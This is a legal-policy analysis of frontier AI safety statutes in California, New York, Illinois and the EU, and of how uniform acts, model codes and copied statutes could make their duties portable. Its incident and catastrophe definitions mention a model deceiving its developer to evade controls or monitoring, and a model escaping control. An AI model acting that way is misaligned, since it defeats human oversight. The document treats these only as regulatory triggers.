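# Designing AI safety obligations that transfer across jurisdictions and levels of government

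## What a portable obligation is, and the frontier AI laws so far

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. The European Union included rules for these models in its AI Act in 2024. California's governor signed a narrower statute in September 2025, New York's did the same that December, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Congress has passed no federal equivalent, and *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a push by the states to build a national framework themselves. A small number of developers sell the same models in all of these places, so they are regulated by all of these governments.

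A *portable obligation* is a legal duty that another legislature can adopt, or another regulator accept, without changing whom it covers, what it requires or how officials enforce it. Copying a statute's text is easy, but every statute depends on things outside its text, such as a criminal code, an agency with staff, or a constitution that ranks one level of government above another. A legislature that borrows the text does not get those with it.

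### Four tests

A duty passes the *coverage* test if the same text applies to the same conduct in both places. New York copied California's definitions almost word for word, including that of "frontier developer", but exempted accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. A private university in New York could therefore train and release a very large model for research without any duties under the state's law, while a private university in California would have to publish a report on the model.

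The *filing* test is whether one document can serve several regulators. Public documents pass easily because officials anywhere can read a company's website, but confidential filings are harder. California, New York and Illinois all require the largest developers to send a summary of how they assess the risks of using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California, the company chooses the alternative schedule and informs the agency in writing. In New York and Illinois, the agency has to agree to it, so a schedule that is lawful in California may not be lawful in the other two states.

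Under the *consequence* test, a breach should have about the same consequences wherever it happens. California caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for each violation after the first. The gap is small for companies of this size. It would be much larger if only some states let private citizens sue over these duties, but so far none does.

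A duty passes the *survival* test if it stays in force when a higher level of government legislates. City duties already fail in Illinois, where the state's act reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so a Chicago ordinance that repeated the act word for word would have no effect. California bars local rules on the subject adopted since the start of 2025. Congress could likewise override state duties, and a discussion draft of June 2026 would suspend state laws on AI development for three years.

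A duty can pass one test and fail the next, and it can be portable in only one direction. California gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois give 72 hours. A company that reports within 72 hours meets the deadline in all three states, but one that takes California's full 15 days breaks the law in the other two.

### Identical rules, equivalent rules and mutual recognition

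Legislatures can try to meet these tests in different ways, which discussions of "harmonisation" often fail to distinguish. One is *identical rules*, where each statute uses the same words. All three states require a developer releasing a frontier model to publish the same seven items: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's supported languages, its types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. One web page satisfies all three states, but each state's officials may come to interpret the words differently.

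*Equivalent rules* are worded differently, but one government treats compliance with another's rule as compliance with its own. One example is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026 and a different text from the act the state adopted in July. Under the bill, a developer that agreed to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements would count as having met the Illinois ones, and the EU would not have to do anything in return. Illinois would give up some control over its own law, because legislators and officials in Brussels would decide part of its content.

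*Mutual recognition* is a two-way agreement between governments. For instance, the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Union's medicines regulators rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, so one visit can serve both. Each keeps its own rules but accepts the other's inspectors, which takes more trust than accepting a text. None of the three state laws provides for anything like this. The closest provision is a clause that lets developers report incidents under a federal standard, if a suitable one ever exists.

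### The three state laws

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and imposed duties on operators of computing clusters. Newsom then commissioned an expert report, published in June 2025, that emphasized transparency. Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, followed that advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

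New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul announced the signing on 19 December (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, 2026). Before the signed text took effect, an amending act in March 2026 repealed the whole article and replaced it, to bring New York's law closer to California's. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets out what New York requires and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

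Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its two heaviest duties, the safety framework and an annual outside audit, start a year later.

| Law | Signed | In effect | Who receives filings | Beyond the shared duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | Whistleblower protection |
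| New York RAISE Act (amended text) | December 2025; replaced March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Ownership disclosure, fees |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Ownership disclosure, fees, whistleblower protection, annual independent audit |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2024 | August 2025 | European AI Office | Wider list of risks; power to designate single models |

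The three states share the same definitions. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning. Whoever trains one is a *frontier developer*, and a *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The laws aim to prevent *catastrophic risk*, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

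All three laws share three core duties. The first is the *frontier AI framework*, a published document in which a large frontier developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian law in an archive of AI legislation, lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the company's capability thresholds, the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its use of outside assessors. The New York and Illinois laws list the same ten. The statutes leave the substance to the company, but they require it to "write, implement, comply with" and publish the document, and a developer that departs from its own framework can be penalized. This helps portability a good deal, because the company is bound mostly by its own text, which is the same in every state.

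Frontier developers must publish a *transparency report* with each release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report includes the seven basic items, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Illinois also requires those summaries to be machine-readable, so a report drafted only for California might not comply there.

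The third duty is the *incident report*. A frontier developer must tell the state about any *critical safety incident*, a term that covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

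If life is in imminent danger, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and direct the report to whichever authority can act on it.

Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the three laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a "de facto national compliance standard", on the ground that developers will run their models in these three states and everywhere else. Levi and colleagues, writing about the same statute in the same summer, see an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are fair. The laws' coverage is nearly uniform, but developers must file with three agencies on three sets of terms, and only one state requires an audit.

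Comparisons of the laws should rely on the statutes, because even careful summaries are out of date. Levi and colleagues give New York a threshold of 100 casualties and $100 million in computing costs, but those figures come from the text New York repealed. A think-tank comparison that is otherwise the best available gives the Illinois reporting deadline as 15 days, while the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, sets it at 72 hours.

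As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force. New York has opened its register for large developers, who must enrol by 1 January. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced the unit on 17 November. A comparison of these laws therefore has plenty of text to draw on but almost no practice.

### Europe, and who else has legislated

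The EU AI Act is a general statute on artificial intelligence with a chapter on general-purpose models. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models, those with *systemic risk*, must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against cyberattack. Systemic risk is the EU's broader term for the large-scale dangers of such models. A model is in this group if its training passed a compute threshold, which is lower than the American one, or if the European AI Office designates it.

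The act words these duties loosely and leaves the detail to a Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025, shortly before the duties began to apply. Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs commits to specific measures, including a safety and security framework much like the American ones, and can use the code to show that it complies with the act. This arrangement is harder to copy than a statute, because a legislature that borrowed only the act's wording would get four broad sentences without the detail needed to apply them.

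Outside Europe and the three states, the closest parallel is South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026. Most of it concerns other matters, such as labelling AI output and using AI in sensitive fields like health care. But one article requires operators of systems above a compute threshold, set by government decree, to identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life and to have a process to monitor and handle safety incidents. The operator submits the results to the science ministry. A company's Korean submission and its Californian framework would therefore contain much of the same information, but for different readers.

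According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, dated 22 October 2026, California, New York and Illinois were still the only US states that had enacted frontier AI laws. Similar bills were pending in Massachusetts and Michigan in mid-2026. Virginia and Connecticut have instead legislated on independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that check AI systems.

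### Agreement on how, disagreement on what

The broadest comparison of these texts is *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It covers nine documents up to June 2026. Six are state bills: the vetoed SB 1047, the three laws above, and the Massachusetts and Michigan proposals. The other three are the safety chapter of the European code, the commitments AI companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and a model framework the AI company Anthropic offered to legislators.

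Under all nine, the developer of a dangerous model should have a safety framework, publish it (with redactions if necessary), assess the model's risks and take measures to reduce them. Nearly all add security for the model itself, and most include whistleblower protection and incident reports. CSIS finds four differences in what the rules apply to: which businesses have duties, how large a model must be, which risks count, and how much harm makes a catastrophe.

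Europe and the American states differ most on the last of these. The European definition of a serious incident includes the death of one person, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice and a user dies, that could well be a reportable incident in the EU. It would not be one under the state laws, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it, and one death is far below the threshold of 50.

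Two things limit how much a drafter can take from the agreement. First, the nine texts are not independent judgements. CSIS traces the convergence to the same people working on several texts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired the group that wrote the European code's measures on reducing technical risk, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped to write both the Californian expert report and the code. Largely the same companies also gave comments. Second, only the three state laws are binding statutes in their own right; the rest are a voluntary code, a set of pledges, a company's proposal, two pending bills and a bill that failed.

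The other limit is that the agreed measures are ones the large developers had already adopted. In SB 53's findings, the legislature calls published frameworks an industry best practice. Legislatures left out heavier provisions. The shutdown requirement was lost when SB 1047 failed, New York removed a ban on releasing models that pose unacceptable risk, and both New York and California dropped compulsory outside evaluation before finalizing their texts. So the record shows that light duties industry already accepts transfer well between legislatures, but it contains very little evidence about heavier ones. The Illinois audit is the first real trial of a heavier duty, though OpenAI and Anthropic both backed that bill, according to the Daily Herald.

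The three states that have legislated now mostly agree on scope. They use the same model threshold, revenue threshold and definition of catastrophe, so scope is close to settled for anyone drafting a fourth state law, provided the legislature accepts California's choices. It is still the main problem for drafters in a country that looks to both the EU and California.

### Few developers, many regimes

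These laws cover very few companies. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted models from only two companies above the states' compute threshold in May 2026. Developers disclose little about training, so the true number is probably higher, but still only a handful.

AI firms worry about having to satisfy conflicting demands with one product. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, contrasts them with pork producers, who can build separate pens to meet California's animal welfare rules. It argues that AI developers cannot train a separate model for each state, because each training run takes months and a second would cost a billion dollars. Any change one state requires in training would therefore affect everyone.

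The argument holds for rules that change how a model is trained, but the three state laws barely affect training. They require companies to produce documents, file reports and follow their own frameworks. The burdens of divergence under these laws are staff time, legal risk and fees, which New York and Illinois charge large developers to fund the laws' administration. Because so few companies share that expense, each new state that copies the arrangement adds a noticeable charge, though a trivial one next to the cost of a training run. The argument would be stronger if states began to require particular safeguards, or forbid releases, on conflicting terms.

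Regulators have their own reasons to care about portability, though these get less attention. People in every state use the same models, so when only one state receives an incident report, the others are left uninformed about a danger they share. The three laws differ on who can receive these reports. New York lets its office pass them to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. California and Illinois list the recipients as the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. That last category probably doesn't include another state's regulator, so New York may be free to warn California even where California's authority to warn New York is unclear. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using a platform that financial regulators already have as a secure channel among the states.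 New York is well placed to start because its AI office is part of its financial regulator.

Other countries may have no office to receive incident reports. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most had institutions and policies in place but were weaker on verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, though the study may have missed arrangements that governments don't publicise. Still, in most of these countries, a parliament that adopted California's reporting duty would also have to create or equip an office to read the reports.

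## Choosing between uniform acts, model codes and copied statutes

Drafters of a portable obligation have to decide early which parts must be identical everywhere and which each legislature can write for itself. A workable rule is to standardize the parts where different wording would force developers to repeat work. These include definitions, thresholds, the required contents of published documents and the events that trigger a report, because they determine what a developer has to calculate, write or monitor. If they vary, officials in different states also end up counting different things. Each legislature can write its own provisions on the agency's name and budget, the procedure for imposing penalties and the route of appeal, since these mostly concern one state's officials and have to fit its administrative law anyway. Deadlines can also vary, provided companies work to the shortest.

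Legislatures can use several instruments to keep shared provisions identical. A *uniform act* is a statute that a common body drafts for every state to enact with as few changes as possible. A *model code* is a template that its drafters expect each legislature to adapt. A legislature can also copy another state's statute, with no common drafter, or adopt an outside document *by reference*, giving it legal force by naming it. The frontier AI laws are copied statutes, and they are new compared with instruments that have been used for a century or more.

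### What identical text is worth

The usual argument for uniformity is that it reduces costs. In *Uniformity, Choice of Law and Software Sales*, Kobayashi and Ribstein (1999) grant, even though they were sceptical of uniform laws, that a common text helps people who trade quickly across state lines, because they don't have to find out which state's law governs each sale. The saving is smaller for frontier AI, because the few frontier developers all have legal departments, whereas commercial law serves millions of buyers and sellers who can't pay a lawyer for every transaction.

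Comparable data is a good reason for states to use the same wording in a safety law. Critical safety incidents should be rare, so any one state will probably receive few reports, and officials will see a pattern only if they pool them. Pooling works if the same events trigger a report in each state. If one state counted near misses and another counted only deaths, the combined figures would mean very little. But agencies may still read the same words differently. One may be quicker than another to conclude that a model's deception of its developer has raised the risk of catastrophe. A shared reporting form and joint guidance would probably do more to prevent such differences than the wording of the statute.

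Kobayashi and Ribstein also point out that court decisions, standard forms and business practices accumulate around a common text. A ruling in one state then helps lawyers in all the others, but less where a legislature has changed the wording. The frontier AI laws will benefit less from this than a commercial code does, because private citizens cannot sue over the core duties and few cases will reach a judge. Agency guidance will have to take the place of precedent.

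Uniform acts might also limit *spillovers*, the costs that one state's law imposes on people in another. A legislature in a state with no AI companies could pass a very strict rule and bear almost none of the expense, whereas a common text could in principle weigh the interests of all the states. Kobayashi and Ribstein doubt that it would, because a legislature that gains from pushing costs onto outsiders has reason to refuse a uniform act that would stop it. A federal law is therefore the more complete remedy. A 2025 essay in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argues that the preference for uniform rules probably improves law on average, but that legislators should abandon it where it stops serving its purpose.

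### What it costs

Kobayashi and Ribstein object mainly to the timing of uniform lawmaking. They argue that it moves in jumps: drafters spend years producing a text, the states adopt it, and it stays the same until the drafters find the time and money to start again. This process suits the sale of goods better than a field in which the technology changes during the drafting. They were writing about software licences in 1999, and their objection surely applies more strongly to frontier models. If every state adopts the same rule early, nobody finds out whether a different one would have worked better.

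Variation between states may teach little, however, because the same few developers are subject to all of these laws at once, so it will be hard to tell which state's rule changed a company's behaviour. A developer that hires an auditor because Illinois requires one will have audited the models it sells everywhere. Still, Illinois is the only state that will find out whether auditors can do this work at a reasonable price, and requiring identical text would have prevented the attempt. Illinois kept the shared duties nearly intact and added the audit as a separate requirement. That looks like the best way to combine a common text with an experiment, because another state can adopt the shared duties without the audit, or add the audit later.

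State legislatures may be better than the official drafters at deciding where uniformity is worthwhile. *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws* (Ribstein and Kobayashi, 1996) found that legislatures tended to adopt the uniform acts for which a cost-benefit analysis favoured uniformity. The drafters also promoted many acts for which the analysis did not favour it, and their influence got some of these enacted. The finding depends on Ribstein and Kobayashi's own classification of subjects, which a defender of the uniform acts could dispute. In their later article, they criticise drafters for promoting whole acts when only some provisions of each need to match.

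Copying a law can also copy its mistakes. Governor Jay Nixon of Missouri vetoed a bill because it referred to the wrong federal statute, an error that lawmakers had pasted from a model bill by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of conservative legislators and companies. Indiana soon had to amend a religious freedom act because the provisions it had borrowed, taken together, gave businesses room to discriminate against gay and transgender people. Both cases come from *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018), which compared the texts of nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread among the states between 1982 and 2014, using the kind of similarity score that detects plagiarism. Less professional legislatures, meaning those with shorter sessions, smaller staffs and lower pay, copied more. The most likely cause was a lack of money for staff, though the evidence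 on that was inconclusive.

California and New York have two of the best-staffed legislatures in the country, so they could check what they borrowed. A state whose legislature meets for a few months every other year may copy the frontier AI text unchanged, including references to agencies and statutes that the state doesn't have.

Joshua Jansa and Robert Dorrell estimated that copied laws were about 12% less successful, according to Route Fifty (2022), a news site for state and local officials. They studied three policies that nearly every state had adopted: anti-bullying laws, bans on youth vaping, and a model law on organ donation. For each state, they compared how much of the text was original with federal survey data and donor registrations. Jansa still thought a copied policy was better than none. He explained the difference by saying that negotiating a text brings in the people who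 will have to make it work, but the study did not test this.

The result probably transfers only in part. Anti-bullying laws work through thousands of local schools, so local fit matters a lot, while frontier AI laws regulate a few companies that behave much the same in every state. But a state agency still has to receive the reports, read them and act on them, so Jansa's warning about clumsy implementation seems to apply fully to that work. This is another reason to copy the definitions and leave the administrative sections to each legislature.

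Critics of uniformity worry most that states seeking a single text will settle on the least demanding one. Kobayashi and Ribstein observe that drafters of uniform acts want as many enactments as possible, so they avoid anything that legislatures might refuse. Lobbyists also get more for their money from one drafting committee than from 50 legislatures. Unofficial copying has a similar weakness. In a 2015 post on the London School of Economics' blog site, Garrett and Jansa reported that on the two issues they studied, legislators had tended to work from interest groups' model bills rather than from other states' experiments.

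For frontier AI, it is harder to say what the alternative to a common text would have been. When California's SB 1047 failed, no other state had a law to match, so pressure to adopt a common text cannot have caused its failure. A legislature that gives up a modest common text may end up with no law at all.

### Uniform acts and their record

The Uniform Law Commission (ULC) has drafted laws for the American states since 1892. The states appoint its more than 300 members, who are unpaid lawyers and include judges, legislators and professors. *Wisconsin's Role in the Uniform Law Commission* (Gary and Rosenberg, 2021) describes how an act begins. A commissioner, a bar association or an industry group proposes a subject. A scope committee may pass it to a study committee, which researches the area and gauges support. The executive committee then decides whether to go ahead.

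A drafting committee then takes over, and its *reporter*, usually a law professor, writes the text. The American Bar Association (ABA) sends an adviser, and interested groups can attend as observers. The whole commission normally debates the draft line by line at two successive annual meetings. Each state then casts one vote, and the draft is approved if a majority of the states present, and at least 20 states, vote for it. Gary and Rosenberg estimate that study takes a year or more and drafting takes two or more.

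None of this makes law, so commissioners have to go home and find a sponsor, and legislators can amend the bill like any other. In Wisconsin, committees of the state bar review each act and often ask for changes, which are occasionally so extensive that the result no longer counts as the uniform act. In Pennsylvania, the law firm Stradley Ronon expects an act on consumer debt judgments to pass only with non-uniform changes that satisfy a legal aid organisation (*Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting*, 2026).

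The commission's greatest success is the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which covers sales, bank payments, secured loans and other commercial dealings. Work on it began in 1940, and the commission approved it in 1951. Every state eventually adopted all or part of it, although the number of local changes troubled the original drafters. The American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, professors and practitioners with great prestige in the courts, co-sponsors the code, and legislatures have usually accepted revisions almost as a formality. But industry opposed the 2002 revisions to the sales articles, no state enacted them, and the sponsors withdrew them in 2011.

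Another clear success was the 1968 uniform act on child custody jurisdiction, which every state enacted. It was meant to stop parents who lost a custody case from taking the child to another state and trying again. The harm came from differences between state laws, so each state needed the others to have the same rule. Commissioners have had much less success where a state did not need its law to match the others. Fewer than half the states adopted the whole Uniform Probate Code, only Wisconsin enacted the Uniform Marital Property Act, and no state enacted a 1937 act on time limits for lawsuits.

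Trade also seems to influence whether states adopt uniform acts. Smythe's *Why Was the Uniform Sales Act Adopted in Some States* examines a forerunner of the UCC that 34 states adopted between 1906 and 1947. States with strong manufacturing interests, good transport links and neighbours that had already adopted the act were more likely to adopt it. Most Southern states, which resisted legal unification and had poorer connections to the national transport network, did not.

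The most instructive comparison is between two acts on electronic commerce that the commission approved in 1999. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) provides, in essence, that nobody can deny a contract or signature legal effect merely because it is electronic. Forty-nine states have enacted it, and New York, the exception, has its own statute. The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) set out a full body of contract law for software and online information. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted it. Several other states passed laws to shield their residents from contracts that specified UCITA as the governing law, and the commission stopped promoting it in 2003.

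The acts differed most in who stood to lose. UETA removed an obstacle for everyone. UCITA made licence terms enforceable even if customers saw them only after paying, provided that they then accepted the terms, for instance by using the program, and could have returned it for a refund instead. Software producers wanted this. Consumer groups, librarians, film studios and the Federal Trade Commission criticised the act, and in April 1999 the ALI abandoned the attempt to make it part of the UCC. Kobayashi and Ribstein predicted that year that UCITA would do badly. Their data showed that states usually adopted uniform acts on commercial subjects, but they thought that the controversy and the loss of the UCC's name would matter more.

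A 2000 federal statute on electronic signatures also gave states that wanted to keep control of the subject a reason to adopt UETA's wording unchanged. It let a state replace the federal rules with its own if it enacted UETA in its official form or met certain other conditions.

The duties that the three frontier AI laws share resemble UETA because publishing a framework is a small burden on developers and takes nothing from any other organised group. A duty to submit to audit, or liability for harm, would set developers against other groups, much as UCITA set software firms against their customers. A drafter should expect common text on disclosure to spread easily, and text that goes further to meet the kind of opposition UCITA did.

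### Model codes, accreditation and adoption by reference

The ALI did not ask states to enact its 1962 Model Penal Code identically. More than 30 states drew on it when they rewrote their criminal codes in the following decades, but none enacted the whole. Its most successful part is its set of four mental states: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Many states adopted that scheme or something close to it but kept their own crimes and punishments. A model code can therefore spread a vocabulary without spreading the same duties. A shared vocabulary would be some help to a country discussing "catastrophic risk" with California, but it wouldn't let a company file one report in both places.

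Insurance regulators added a penalty for states that don't adopt their model laws. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the states' insurance regulators, writes model laws on matters such as how much capital an insurer must hold. Around 1990, after a series of insolvencies and criticism in Congress, it began to accredit state insurance departments. To qualify, a state needs laws that are the same as, or substantially similar to, a list of the association's standards, and it is reviewed again every five years. Other states rely on an accredited department's examinations of the insurers based there. If a state loses its accreditation, several other states may examine its insurers too, so those insurers lobby for the model laws. Every state is now accredited.

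To copy this arrangement, frontier AI regulators would need a benefit they could withhold. None of the three state laws requires developers to undergo an inspection that another state could waive, and Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028. If more states come to require audits, accepting each other's audits would create a comparable incentive.

States and cities adopt building codes by reference. The International Code Council, a private association of building officials and others in the industry, publishes a new edition of its main code every three years. A state or city adopts a particular edition, usually with amendments for local conditions such as snow or earthquakes. Legislatures tend to name the edition because courts in some states object to laws that adopt future versions in advance, which they see as handing lawmaking to a private body. Adoption by reference gets a long technical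 text into law with little effort, but neighbouring towns can end up enforcing editions published several years apart.

Someone also has to pay for the drafting. *Law as a Byproduct* (Kobayashi and Ribstein, 2011) explains that a privately written text needs enactment to have any effect, but enactment removes the copyright that could have funded it. Most private drafters therefore write laws as a by-product of some other activity, with mixed motives. Anthropic's model framework for legislators fits that description, because the company will have to obey any law that results from it. The text may still be good, but a legislature should read it as an interested party's proposal.

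The instruments that spread furthest did so for different reasons. The custody act solved a problem that no state could solve alone, UETA placed little burden on anyone and had congressional backing, and accreditation put states that refused at a disadvantage. Drafting quality doesn't explain much of the difference in uptake, since the same commission wrote both UETA and UCITA.

### New York takes California's text

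The frontier AI laws had no common drafter. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act three months before California's governor signed SB 53, so New York did not begin by copying. Governor Hochul had until the end of 2025 to decide on the bill (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). She signed it with a memorandum of her concerns, on condition that lawmakers agreed to *chapter amendments*. A New York governor cannot rewrite a bill, so one who wants changes usually signs it as passed, and the legislature enacts the agreed changes as a separate chapter of the next year's laws. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

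Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the versions. The main changes were these:

| Provision | Signed December 2025 | Replacement, March 2026 | Same as California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $5 million in computing costs on one frontier model and over $100 million in total | Revenue above $500 million, affiliates included | Yes |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, or distilled from such a model | Over 10^26 operations | Yes |
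| Casualties that count | 100 or more | More than 50 | Yes |
| Main document | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework | Yes |
| Report on each new model | None | Transparency report | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | Required | None | Yes |
| Ban on releases with unreasonable risk | Yes | None | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | No; California has it |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | First violation only |
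| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | No; California allows 15 days |
| Ownership disclosure and fees | None | Required | No |

(*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another.)

Much of this supports the critics who expect uniformity to favour the least demanding text, since the amendments removed the heaviest duties and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. But they also broadened the law by halving the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe and by dropping the $100 million test, so that a cheaply trained model can now qualify. However, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* argues that fewer companies now have the heavier duties, because the revenue test excludes developers that spend heavily but earn little.

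The rewrite also left only California with whistleblower protections written for frontier developers' employees, though both states had protected whistleblowers before it. A legislature that wanted the two laws to match would have kept New York's. New York seems to have used California's text mainly as common ground in a negotiation, adopting its definitions and documents while the parties bargained over everything else.

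Kobayashi and Ribstein use the term *undirected uniformity* for agreement that arises without an official drafter, as when other states have copied Delaware's company law for generations. Kobayashi and Ribstein trust such a text more than a committee's because it has won out over competing laws. That reasoning doesn't carry over to frontier AI. A business can choose to incorporate in Delaware, so a state with worse rules loses businesses. A developer that prefers California's law is still bound by New York's unless it keeps its models out of New York altogether. The spread of California's text is therefore good evidence that politicians and companies want one text, but weak evidence that this one is the best available.

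### Is anyone drafting a common text?

The Uniform Law Commission (ULC) has no project on frontier AI safety, judging by the committees it listed in spring 2026 and the acts it approved that summer. The closest entry in its *Study Committees* is a committee on state governments' use of AI, which dates from September 2023. The committee's charge, as reproduced by CDIA, a trade association for credit bureaus and similar firms, covers procurement, audits, bias and appeals. The ULC's *Drafting Committees* also lists an inactive project on pornographic deepfakes. New subjects in the ULC's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) ranged from fraudulent property deeds to pet ownership after divorce. The four acts that commissioners approved in July concerned trusts, Native American child welfare, military families' professional licences and gifts to minors.

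The ALI has begun a set of principles on civil liability for harm from AI, addressed mainly to courts. The insurance commissioners issued a model bulletin in 2023 on insurers' use of AI, and about half the states have adopted it. Neither covers the duties of frontier developers.

The ULC's criteria help to explain the gap. It generally avoids politically controversial subjects and those on which few states are likely to enact a law. Its timetable is also a problem. If the commission authorised a study in January 2027, a year of study and two years of drafting would lead to a final vote at its annual meeting in the summer of 2030, and legislatures would start only after that. By comparison, California, New York and Illinois all enacted their laws within a little over nine months.

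Such a committee may also struggle to write precise rules for frontier AI. Kobayashi and Ribstein draw on a theory by the law professors Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott that uniform drafters write precise rules when one interest group dominates and the drafters know the subject. When rival groups compete and the drafters lack expertise, they write vague rules or leave the law as it was. Frontier AI fits the second description fairly well. The commission would be better at drafting the routine provisions that each state has had to invent for itself: a common incident form, rules for sharing confidential reports between agencies, and a shared clause on interpretation. These are less contentious, and a joint text would help even if the states still disagreed about audits.

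### Who keeps the texts together

Copied statutes diverge once legislators start amending them, and uniform acts have several safeguards against this that the frontier AI laws lack. The UCC has a permanent editorial board, with members from both sponsoring bodies, which meets twice a year, recommends revisions and publishes commentaries. Most uniform acts also come with *official comments*, in which the drafters explain each section. Courts in different states consult the same comments, so they are more likely to interpret the text alike. However, Kobayashi and Ribstein complain that drafters use the comments to deal with controversial matters they could not settle in the text, and the comments' authority is doubtful because legislators may never have voted on them. Uniform acts also usually have a clause telling courts to consider the need for uniformity among the states that have enacted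 the same law.

A fourth state could easily write such a clause into its frontier AI law. The clause would have more effect if it named the statutes that judges and officials should consult, since no central body keeps a list. The comments would take more work. The agencies in California, New York and Illinois could publish joint guidance on, for example, when a model has become "substantially modified" and needs a new report. Such guidance doesn't bind a court, but very few of these questions will reach one.

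Once dozens of legislatures have enacted a uniform act, any revision breaks the uniformity until they have all adopted it, so drafters put revisions off. Fifty-two jurisdictions have adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which the Uniform Law Commission last amended in 1985. The commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees* (2025) announces a committee to draft amendments and notes numerous changes in law, practice and technology over those 40 years. The interval for the act on gifts to minors was 43 years. Trade secrets law remained workable despite the delay, but a computing threshold for AI models would almost certainly need revising sooner.

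The frontier AI laws have the opposite problem. On 15 May 2026, seven weeks after Hochul signed the rewrite, Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced bill S10456. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would direct the state's AI office to adopt regulations by 1 July 2028 that set minimum standards for large developers' frameworks, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would have to review the regulations every year and update them where it found this necessary in light of new science, incidents or gaps in the rules.

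This would change the main duty, though a reader comparing the statutes might miss it. At present a framework that satisfies California will largely satisfy New York, because the company decides what goes into it under each heading. Under the bill, New York officials could find the same document inadequate. The word "unreasonable" also recalls the ban on releases that lawmakers removed in March, which depended on unreasonable risk. The bill would bring back a version of that test through regulation, but would apply it to the company's framework and not directly to the release of a model. In writing the rules, the office would have to consider other states' laws and international standards, but could depart from them.

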